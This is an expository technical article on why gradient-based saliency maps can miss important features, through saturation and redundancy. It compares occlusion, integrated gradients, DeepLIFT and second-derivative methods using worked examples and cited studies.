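# Limits of gradient-based saliency: why small input changes can miss the features that matter

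## What a gradient saliency map measures

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the map is usually a heatmap the size of the photograph, with one score per pixel. Gradient saliency, one of the earliest methods for deep networks, scores each pixel by the rate at which the output changes when the pixel's value changes very slightly. The method also works for columns of a table and for tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Any input part that receives a score is called a "feature". People still use the method, and Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, describe gradient-based maps as especially popular for image classifiers because they are simple and take little computation.

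Most users want to check what a model relies on. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that the winning method in an image-recognition competition recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. Organisers and entrants had overlooked it for years, though a good explanation can expose such a cue from a single test image. In medicine, a map could point a doctor to the part of a scan behind a model's recommendation. Researchers who study language models use gradients to shortlist internal components for closer work. In each case, wrongly scoring a feature as unimportant does more harm than it seems to, because people tend not to investigate low-scoring features further, whereas a feature wrongly scored as important at least gets a second look. The watermark may stay in the data, the doctor may skip a region of the scan,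 or the component may never make the shortlist.

### From a derivative to a picture

Treat the trained network as a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, such as the brightness values of an image, and its output f(x) is one number, the score for a class such as "dog". Training has already settled the network's internal weights, so only the input varies. The partial derivative of f with respect to one feature xᵢ is a limit:

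∂f/∂xᵢ = lim (ε → 0) of [f(x with xᵢ + ε in place of xᵢ) − f(x)] / ε

If the derivative of the score with respect to a feature is 3, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all d features at the input x. Together with f(x), it gives the best straight-line approximation to the network near x, but the approximation may be inaccurate farther away.

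Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make saliency maps for deep image classifiers. They ran an image through a network trained on 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. They then used backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used in training, to compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value in a single backward pass. They took absolute values, and for a colour image they kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel. They differentiated the raw score, before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In describing a companion technique in the same paper, they explained that they used raw scores because a class's probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of other classes.

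"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" interprets a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the class score most. Such pixels were expected to lie on the object, so the paper tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without object positions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A separate colour-segmentation step filled in parts of the object that the map had missed, and locating an object does not show which features the network used.

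The appeal of a gradient saliency map is its speed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) starts from the more obvious experiment of altering each patch of an image in turn and rerunning the network, which takes one forward pass for every patch and every way of altering it. The gradient covers all pixels at once, but only for infinitesimal changes to each pixel, which the book calls a "huge restriction".

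### Gradient times input, and occlusion

A close variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, giving the score xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reports that this improved the maps substantially, and describes the score as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A sharper map is not by itself a reason to prefer the method, because multiplying by the image puts the image's own edges into the map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that nobody had determined how much of the sharpness came from those edges.

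Occlusion does without calculus. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. With the square over the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". The version for single features replaces xᵢ with a baseline value that stands for absence, often zero, and takes the difference:

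occlusion score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

Ancona and colleagues show how closely occlusion and gradient times input are related. The occlusion score equals xᵢ times the *average* derivative as that feature moves from zero to its actual value, with the other features held fixed. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the actual value. The two scores therefore agree when the derivative is constant over that range, but can differ greatly when it varies.

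### What would change the score, and what produced it

Take a model with two inputs, f = 3a + b, at the point a = 1, b = 10. The output is 13.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Removal (set to zero) | 13 − 10 = 3 | 13 − 3 = 10 |

The gradient ranks a first, while the other two rank b first. Both rankings are correct, and neither is approximate, because the function is linear. The gradient's ranking is useful for choosing which input to change by 0.1 to raise the output most, and the other ranking is useful for explaining the output of 13, since b contributed 10 of it.

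Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar would return more in the second, but the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. They call attribution "local" when it describes the effect of the next dollar and "global" when it describes how much each investment contributes to the total, and they think people usually want the global kind from an explanation. Samek and Müller similarly say that gradient methods technically explain the change in a prediction rather than the prediction itself.

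The gradient also depends on the units of each input. Suppose b counts single items and someone records it in tens instead, so that its value is 1 and the model becomes 3a + 10b. The model's behaviour is the same, but b's derivative is now 10, which is larger than a's. Gradient times input gives 3 for a and 10 for b in either unit. The problem is easy to miss with images because pixels share a common scale, but it arises in tables with columns such as age and blood pressure, which have different units.

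Fong and Vedaldi (2017) raise a related objection in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A linear model has the same gradient for every input. In the example, the gradient is (3, 1) even at a = 10, b = 0, where b contributes nothing. A linear image classifier would therefore produce the same map for a robin and for a blank wall, and they conclude that such a map cannot count as saliency. Vedaldi also co-wrote the 2013 paper, which used a linear model as its motivating example. That paper's reasoning does support the weaker claim that large weights show which pixels matter to the classifier *in general*, but it doesn't explain which pixels matter in a particular image. A deep network's gradient does vary from image to image, but Fong and Vedaldi think this only reduces the problem. They suggest that the remaining problem is why gradient maps look diffuse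 and highlight regions with no obvious relevance.

Others consider the constant map reasonable. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from two properties that both sound desirable. The first is that wherever a model is linear, the scores should depend only on its parameters there, because its response to a given change is the same from any starting point. The second is that f(x) should be recoverable from the map and the input. They prove that for models made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are, no saliency map can satisfy both in general. Roughly, this is because a linear model with D inputs has D weights plus a constant, and D scores cannot encode D + 1 numbers. Arguing over which map is correct is therefore pointless until someone has said what they want to know. A feature's importance is how much the output changes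 under a specified change to that feature, so it has no fixed value until that change is specified.

### The changes a method considers

A perturbation is a change made to an input to see how the output responds, and a method's perturbation space is the set of perturbations it considers. Fong and Vedaldi argue that an explanation's meaning depends largely on what "varying the input" means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) extend this point to every method of this family, since each relies on assumptions such as the choice of a baseline or a distribution of perturbations. These choices visibly affect the explanations. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

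A perturbation space is narrow in size when it contains only tiny changes. Tiny changes miss a feature whose effect has levelled off at the current input, which is called saturation.

A gradient saliency map can also be narrow because it measures the effect of changing one feature at a time. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a bicycle in a photograph is still easy to recognise after any single pixel is deleted, so each pixel of the wheel is unimportant on its own. Deleting the whole wheel makes recognition much harder, and no sum of single-pixel effects would reveal this. Similarly, when Ancona and colleagues covered images with grey patches of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large.

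Finally, a space may allow only one kind of change. Painting a region grey, filling it with noise and blurring it all "delete" it, but a network may react differently to each.

The gradient is the limiting case of small size and of one feature at a time. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make this exact. They judge a set of scores by how well it predicts the drop in output under a chosen family of perturbations: multiply each score by the amount its feature moved, add up the products, and compare the total with the real drop. Now let the family consist of lowering one feature by ε. The best possible score for that feature is

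[f(x) − f(x with xᵢ − ε in place of xᵢ)] / ε

and as ε shrinks to zero this becomes the derivative. Let ε equal the feature's whole value instead, so that the change removes it, and the best score times that value is exactly the occlusion score. The formula is the same in both cases and only the step differs.

For infinitesimal changes to a smooth function, considering one feature at a time loses nothing, because the effects of simultaneous changes add up. With larger changes, it can miss features that substitute for one another or matter only in combination. Single-feature occlusion makes larger changes but still alters one feature at a time, so it also leaves the bicycle wheel unexplained.

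### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The literature uses the word "sensitivity" for three different things, and papers on saliency often contain more than one of them.

A gradient saliency map directly measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, which is how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) therefore classes gradient saliency as a "local sensitivity" method.

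Other work uses "sensitivity" to describe the explanation itself. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation's scores over all inputs within a small distance r of the original. Low values are considered good because a map that shifts when the image barely changes is hard to trust. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, estimates max-sensitivity by adding random noise to the input and recomputing the explanation. A low value does not show that an explanation is accurate, however. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect result. The gradient of 3a + b, for example, is the same for every input, so its max-sensitivity is zero everywhere.

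The third meaning is an axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, think every attribution method should satisfy. Attribution methods divide a model's output among features. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, the axiom, called Sensitivity(a), requires a non-zero score for that feature.

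The limits discussed below concern the output's response to small input changes and the sensitivity axiom, not the instability of explanations. A gradient map can measure that response perfectly and still violate the axiom, because the slope at the input may be zero even though the output rose along the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along the whole path.

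## A two-input network whose gradient is zero

A gradient can be zero for every input that matters, even in a network small enough to check by hand. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, one hidden value h and an output y:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard building block of neural networks, is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. While i₁ + i₂ is below 1, the output is i₁ + i₂. When the sum is 1 or more, h is zero and the output is 1.

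At the point i₁ = i₂ = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A change of 0.01 in either input leaves the sum far above 1, so both derivatives are zero, and so is gradient times input. Occlusion makes a much larger change by setting one input to 0, but the sum is still 1 and the output does not change. All three methods therefore give both inputs a score of zero, even though setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

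### Saturation and redundancy

The derivatives are zero because the output has saturated at 1. The occlusion scores are zero because the inputs are redundant, so either one can be removed and the other will keep the output at 1. At other points of the same network, one of these causes occurs without the other.

| i₁, i₂ | Output | Derivatives | Drop without i₁ | Drop without i₂ | Drop without both |
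|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At (0.6, 0.6) the output is saturated at 1 and both derivatives are zero, but removing either input lowers the output by 0.4. A step of 0.1 would miss this, since the output starts to fall only once an input has dropped by more than 0.2. At (1, 1) no change to a single input works, because with i₂ at 1 the output is 1 for every value of i₁ from zero upwards. (A negative i₁ would lower the output, but it means nothing if the input records how much of something is present.) Larger changes to single features therefore reveal effects hidden by saturation, but redundancy only shows up when several features change together.

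Saturation also occurs in well-trained networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found it throughout a large and accurate image classifier. They suspect that successful training causes it, with the gradient for an important feature starting large while the network is still learning the feature and shrinking once the network has learned it well. Shrikumar and colleagues, however, tested a classifier of handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients chose the pixels about as well as gradient times input did, which suggests that saturation was uncommon in that network.

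*Gradients of Counterfactuals* also warns that removal scores can be too low or too high. If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, the two-input network computes a logical OR, and at (1, 1) the removal scores add up to 0 although the output is 1. For the product i₁ × i₂ at the same point, removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so the removal scores add up to 2.

An experiment by Ancona and colleagues suggests that redundancy affects trained image classifiers too. They compared single-pixel occlusion with integrated gradients on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high importance scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. They then erased pixels in the order each method ranked them. Erasing occlusion's top pixels lowered the classifier's score more at first, but after about 20 pixels, using the integrated gradients ranking lowered it more. They suggest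 that no single pixel in the middle mattered much while its neighbours were still there, but erasing several together lowered the classifier's score.

Units inside a language model can be redundant in the same way. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Switching it off changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible change on the logarithmic scale for prediction error. But training had spread the distinction across many units, as a pattern of activations called a direction. Deleting that direction from the layer's output, which removes it from all the units at once, did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction of the same size. According to the paper, tests on single units systematically understate importance in a redundant network.

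### What the sensitivity axiom covers

Sundararajan and colleagues show with a single input that gradients violate their axiom Sensitivity(a), which forbids a zero score for the only changed feature when the output has changed. Their function is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with the input at x = 2 and the baseline at x = 0. The output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 at the baseline and 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 at the input. Only x has changed, so x must account for the whole difference. But the function has been flat since x = 1, and its derivative at 2 is zero.

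The axiom rules out gradient saliency, which can miss features because of saturation, but not occlusion, which can miss them because of redundancy. When only one feature differs from the baseline, occluding it turns the input into the baseline, so the occlusion score is the full difference in output and the axiom is satisfied. But occlusion still gives both inputs of the two-input network a score of zero. The axiom allows this because (1, 1) and (0, 0) differ in two features, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) have the same output.

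A stronger condition, completeness, covers both by requiring the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. For the two-input network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores must add up to 1, so they cannot both be zero.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness. Draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The point a fraction α of the way along it is x′ + α(x − x′). A feature's score is the average of its derivative along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature travels:

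IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The proof of completeness takes one step. Let g(α) be the output at the point α along the line. By the chain rule, its slope g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, so integrating from 0 to 1 gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′)

For the two-input network with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α), and the sum of the inputs is 2α. Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so each averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the line, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 1.

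Programs approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. Twenty points are too few for the two-input network. With points at 1/20, 2/20 and so on, only nine fall on the rising half. The tenth lands on the corner, where software usually takes ReLU's derivative to be zero. Each input then scores 0.45, for a total of 0.9. With 300 points the total is 0.993.

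A score of 0.5 is a share of the credit and does not predict the effect of removing one input, which is zero. No pair of scores can describe every removal in this network, because matching the single removals requires both scores to be 0, while matching the joint removal requires them to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the five methods they compared, including occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients, predicts the effect of removing every possible subset of features unless the model behaves linearly.

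The even split also depends on the path. Raising i₁ from 0 to 1 first, and then i₂, would give i₁ all the credit, and the total would still be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds to the case by further examining which sets of axioms single out the method. Sarpong and Commey reply that each such result still assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path.

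The remedy fails with some baselines. If the baseline is (0, 1), the output there is already 1, the whole line from the baseline to the input lies in the flat region, and both inputs score zero. Completeness still holds, because the output is the same at the baseline and the input, so the scores should sum to zero. A baseline that already contains one of two redundant features therefore gives the same zeros as occlusion.

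Large networks are rarely exactly flat, so gradients still contribute to the scores where the output has saturated. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) compared the part of the line where the output of the image classifier Inception-v3 was still rising with the part where it had saturated. The scores from the saturated part looked noisier and often dominated the final map. Completeness does not prevent this because it fixes only the sum of the scores, and large positive and negative scores can cancel where the output barely changes.

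### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues get the same split without any intermediate inputs. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input and on a reference, which serves as a baseline, and records how much each value inside the network differs between the two runs. The scores must add up to the difference in output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this condition "summation-to-delta", and it is the same as completeness.

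DeepLIFT then works backwards through the network, using a multiplier wherever backpropagation would use a derivative. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear step such as ReLU, the method's Rescale rule divides the change in the step's output by the change in its input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the values are:

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
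| 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier for ReLU is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5, even though ReLU's derivative at −1 is zero. The linear steps before and after it each have a weight of −1, so the multiplier from i₁ to y is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Since i₁ differs from its reference by 1, it scores 0.5, and so does i₂.

The multiplier of 0.5 is ReLU's average slope between the reference and the input, which is why Ancona and colleagues treat DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to integrated gradients. In their tests, the two methods usually gave very similar scores. The scores differed in networks that multiply values together, where DeepLIFT's scores may no longer add up to the difference in output.

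Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how someone has wired the network, because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for these ratios. They give two networks that produce the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. This is a good reason to prefer integrated gradients for explaining what a model computes, though DeepLIFT needs far fewer passes through the network.

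### A necessary input that scores zero

Both remedies can still miss a feature that the output depends on. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Setting either input to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. But x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), so the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero there. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Rescale rule gives the same scores.

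Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. It gives each input 0.5, and they think the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the one-sided answer misleading. RevealCancel, their second rule for DeepLIFT, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately and also gives each input 0.5. Their objection is stronger if the user wants to know which inputs the model needs, while the one-sided answer makes more sense for finding which input is limiting the output.

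Shrikumar and colleagues also found the problem in a network they trained on simulated DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns. When both were present, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed the relevance of one of them. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

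### Do second derivatives help?

Another possible remedy is to stay at the input and use more information about the function there. The second derivative bends the gradient's straight-line approximation into a parabola. For a change of size d in a single input,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) × d + ½ × f″(x) × d²

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) is smooth, rises from 0 and levels off near 1. At x = 1 its value is 0.993, its slope is 0.034 and its second derivative is −0.168. Removing the feature means moving x to 0, so d = −1.

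| Estimate | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.034 |
| Gradient and second derivative | −0.118 |
| First five derivatives | −0.609 |
| First ten derivatives | −0.980 |
| Actual change | −0.993 |

Adding the second derivative more than triples the estimate, but it still misses 88% of the change. Every derivative at x = 1 contains the factor exp(−5) ≈ 0.007, so the low-order derivatives are all small once the function has saturated. Taylor's theorem gives an exact formula with only two terms, but the second derivative in it must be evaluated at some point between the start and the end of the move. Here that point is x ≈ 0.51, and finding it requires already knowing the change being estimated.

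Second derivatives add no information where a ReLU network is exactly flat. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which uses second derivatives in its scores for language models, illustrates the failure of gradients with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). The gradient there is zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 lifts the output to 0.1. But every second derivative is zero there too, so that part of the HETA score would also miss the effect. The second derivatives of the two-input network are also all zero at (1, 1), including the mixed derivative ∂²y/∂i₁∂i₂, which measures how the effect of one input depends on the other.

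Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, point out that the class scores of a ReLU network have no curvature except at the corners between linear pieces. The loss, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, does curve because of the softmax step. They prove that with many classes and a nearly certain prediction, the Hessian of the loss has one dominant direction, almost parallel to the gradient, so including the Hessian hardly changes the saliency map. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, maps with and without the Hessian were nearly the same when the classifier was confident and differed when it was not. They conjecture that the Hessian makes the map more faithful when the classifier is uncertain, but saturation is more likely when the classifier is confident.

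*SmoothHess* (2023) gets around the missing curvature by smoothing the network's output over nearby inputs before estimating second derivatives. How much this reveals depends on the width of the smoothing. Suppose we add random Gaussian noise to each input of the two-input network at (1, 1) and average the output. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum almost never falls below 1, and the average is almost as flat as the original output. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the sum falls below 1 about 8% of the time. Each derivative of the averaged output is then about 0.08, and the mixed second derivative is about −0.21, which means that raising one input reduces the effect of the other, as expected for redundant inputs. The smoothing works because it includes larger changes and changes to both inputs at once.

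Second derivatives do help at a turning point, where the slope is zero because the function is changing direction. At x = 0, the function x² has a slope of 0 and a second derivative of 2. Moving x to 1 raises the output by 1, which is exactly the second-order estimate, ½ × 2 × 1². The product x₁ × x₂ also has zero slopes at (0, 0), but its mixed derivative of 1 gives the correct estimate that raising both inputs to 1 raises the output to 1. A zero gradient with a large second derivative is therefore a reason to look closer at a feature. If the gradient and second derivatives are all near zero, the feature may be irrelevant or saturated, and a larger input change is needed to tell which.

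## An image classifier that is already sure of its answer

The gradient of a large network is rarely exactly zero, so the gradient map of a saturated classifier still shows bright pixels, but they can be the wrong ones. Sundararajan and colleagues observed this in 2016 with GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They scored each pixel by summing the absolute derivatives of the class probability with respect to its three colour channels. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it.

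The network may have used the background, in which case the map had exposed a quirk of the model, like the watermark on the horse photographs. The map might also have been a poor guide to importance. To find out, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the regions to the left of the camera and above it and ran the network again. The probability should have fallen if the network needed those regions, but it rose slightly, to 0.9966. In the gradient map of the altered photograph, most of the high-scoring pixels were still off the camera.

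This is evidence against using the map to measure importance, although the derivatives were correct. Tiny changes to the highlighted background pixels did change the probability more than tiny changes to most camera pixels. But all of these effects were very small, and the map doesn't show this because its brightness represents only the relative sizes of the scores.

The test doesn't rule out that the background is redundant, as in the two-input network, and could have supported the label if the camera had been missing. But that would be a reason to give the background and the camera similar scores, not to rank the background first.

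### Brightening a photograph from black

Sundararajan and colleagues then checked how common saturation was in the network. They multiplied every pixel value in thirty random photographs by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for all thirty, in most cases by about α = 0.2. This happened even for photographs whose final probability was well below 1, so saturation doesn't require a confident prediction.

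Some flattening is inevitable, because a probability cannot rise above 1. If p is the probability of the class, the chain rule gives

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (gradient of the class's raw score − average gradient of the other raw scores)

where the average weights each of the other classes by its probability. At p = 0.9938 the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.006, so softmax shrinks the gradient roughly 160-fold. *GAUGE* (2026), which describes a classifier for inputs of several kinds, differentiates the raw score for this reason. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so it cannot by itself push the background above the camera.

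The raw scores in GoogLeNet levelled off too, as did the activations in its internal layers. In one of the deepest layers, which has 50,176 values, the activations barely changed once α passed 0.6. Their cosine distance from the activations for the full image, which is zero when two patterns point in the same direction, stayed below 0.01. Switching to raw scores therefore removes only part of the problem.

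Sundararajan and colleagues also drew the gradient map for the reflex camera image at several values of α. In the dark versions, the gradients were large and the highest-scoring pixels lay on the camera. As the image brightened, the gradients shrank almost to zero and the region above the camera gained importance. The usual map is drawn at α = 1, where the probability hardly changes.

However, the classifier's output may level off early simply because the network has learned to ignore brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues presume that its training photographs included some dim ones. Saturation also varied between networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, the output was flat only over the last tenth of the scaling. A small language model's output was flat when the input was near full strength for nearly all of the 20 passages tested. After "the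 shareholders claimed more", the model gave the next word, "than", a probability of 0.53. The word "more" had an integrated gradients score of 0.66 but a gradient score of −0.0009.

### When the slopes flatten

Saturation in an accurate network was surprising because networks learn by following gradients, and near-zero gradients are known to hinder training. This is why the authors hypothesized that the saturation develops after the network has learned.

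One could test this directly by saving copies of a network throughout training and tracking a feature whose importance is known, such as a mark added to every photograph of one class. For each copy, one would measure the slope of the raw class score with respect to the mark and how much that score drops when the mark is removed. The hypothesis predicts that the slope rises and then falls while the effect of removal stays large. If the slope never falls, or is small from the beginning, the hypothesis is wrong.

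*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) has part of such a record, though not for photographs. It computes saliency at every training checkpoint for a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes. The map was unstructured noise after one pass through the data and smooth by the fourth. Over training, the scores concentrated on the inputs where the two classes differ most clearly. However, the paper rescales each map so that its largest score is 1, which would hide any overall shrinkage.

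Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, offer indirect support. They estimated how many of the bends between a ReLU network's linear pieces lie close to a given image. In several image classifiers, the bends moved away from the training images late in training and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. This fits the idea that the function becomes simpler around examples the network has learned well. But a function can be straight and steep, so fewer bends need not mean smaller slopes. They also report that robustness improves late in training as the bends move, but not with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside a network.

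### Removing the top-ranked pixels

Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the gradient map on 150 random photographs. For each method they blacked out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels, a tenth of the image, in 50 steps of 100 pixels. After each step they calculated the average drop in the class score so far. The drop was larger for the integrated gradients ranking. They warn that the altered images are often unnatural, so the score may fall simply because the network never saw similar images in training.

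A second comparison avoided this problem when scoring the maps. It used 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, all chosen because blacking out the box greatly lowered the network's score. On 82 of them, integrated gradients put a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the gradient map did, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. This selection makes the test more convincing than an ordinary localisation test, because the network relied on something in the box. It may also have used the surroundings. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

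### What is left in a flat map

A small extension of the earlier saturation example shows how an irrelevant pixel can outrank an important one. Take

f(x, z) = 1 − exp(−5x) + 0.001 × sin(100z)

at x = 1, z = 0. Removing x lowers the output by 0.993, while no change to z can move it by more than 0.001. But the slope for x is 0.034 and the slope for z is 0.1, so a gradient map ranks z three times as high. The ripple is tiny but steep. Where x still has a large slope the ripple hardly matters, and once x has saturated it dominates the map.

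In deep networks, the gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied untrained ReLU networks with a single number as input and 200 units per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next. They call such gradients "shattered".

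The cause is the way ReLU units switch on and off. A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer, and that a quarter of the layer's units are active for both of two typical inputs. A unit that is active for one input therefore has an even chance of being active for the other. Each extra layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, which halves the correlation between their gradients. After 24 layers the correlation is about one in 17 million. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, where shortcuts carry values past some layers. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the correlation is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

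These results hold for random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The results therefore cannot show how much of the speckle in a trained classifier's saliency map comes from shattering.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in how rounded the corners of their ReLUs were. On every dataset they tried, sharper corners produced grainier gradient maps on average. So at least some of the grain reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes. Averaging the grain away makes a map easier to read, but Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the smoother map then describes a smoother function than the network's own.

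Whether the grain counts as "noise" depends partly on what the map is for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the method's limits. The grain can accurately show how the network responds to tiny changes and still be useless for explaining why the probability reached 0.99.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

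The flat stretch of the path often dominates the scores from integrated gradients. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* measured this effect on 2,500 photographs with three classifiers. It split the path at the point where the raw score had completed 90% of its rise, then compared the scores from the two parts. "Similarity" in the table is cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern.

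| Network | Share of the path before the split | Total size of scores, flat part ÷ rising part | Similarity of full map to rising part | Similarity of full map to flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The flat part accounts for only 10% of the rise, yet in all three networks the final map resembled the map from the flat part more than the one from the rising part. Individual gradients are smaller in the flat part, but it covers more of the path. In Inception-v3 the maps from the two parts had a similarity of only 0.26, so they largely highlighted different pixels.

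The slopes for individual pixels can be large even where the output is flat, because the pixels' effects cancel. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph for which the output's rate of change stays near zero from α = 0.3 onwards while the gradient remains large.

Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so the same irrelevant pixels keep accumulating credit. Shattering in the strict sense would do less harm here, because the irrelevant slopes would behave like white noise and averaging 200 points would shrink them about 14-fold.

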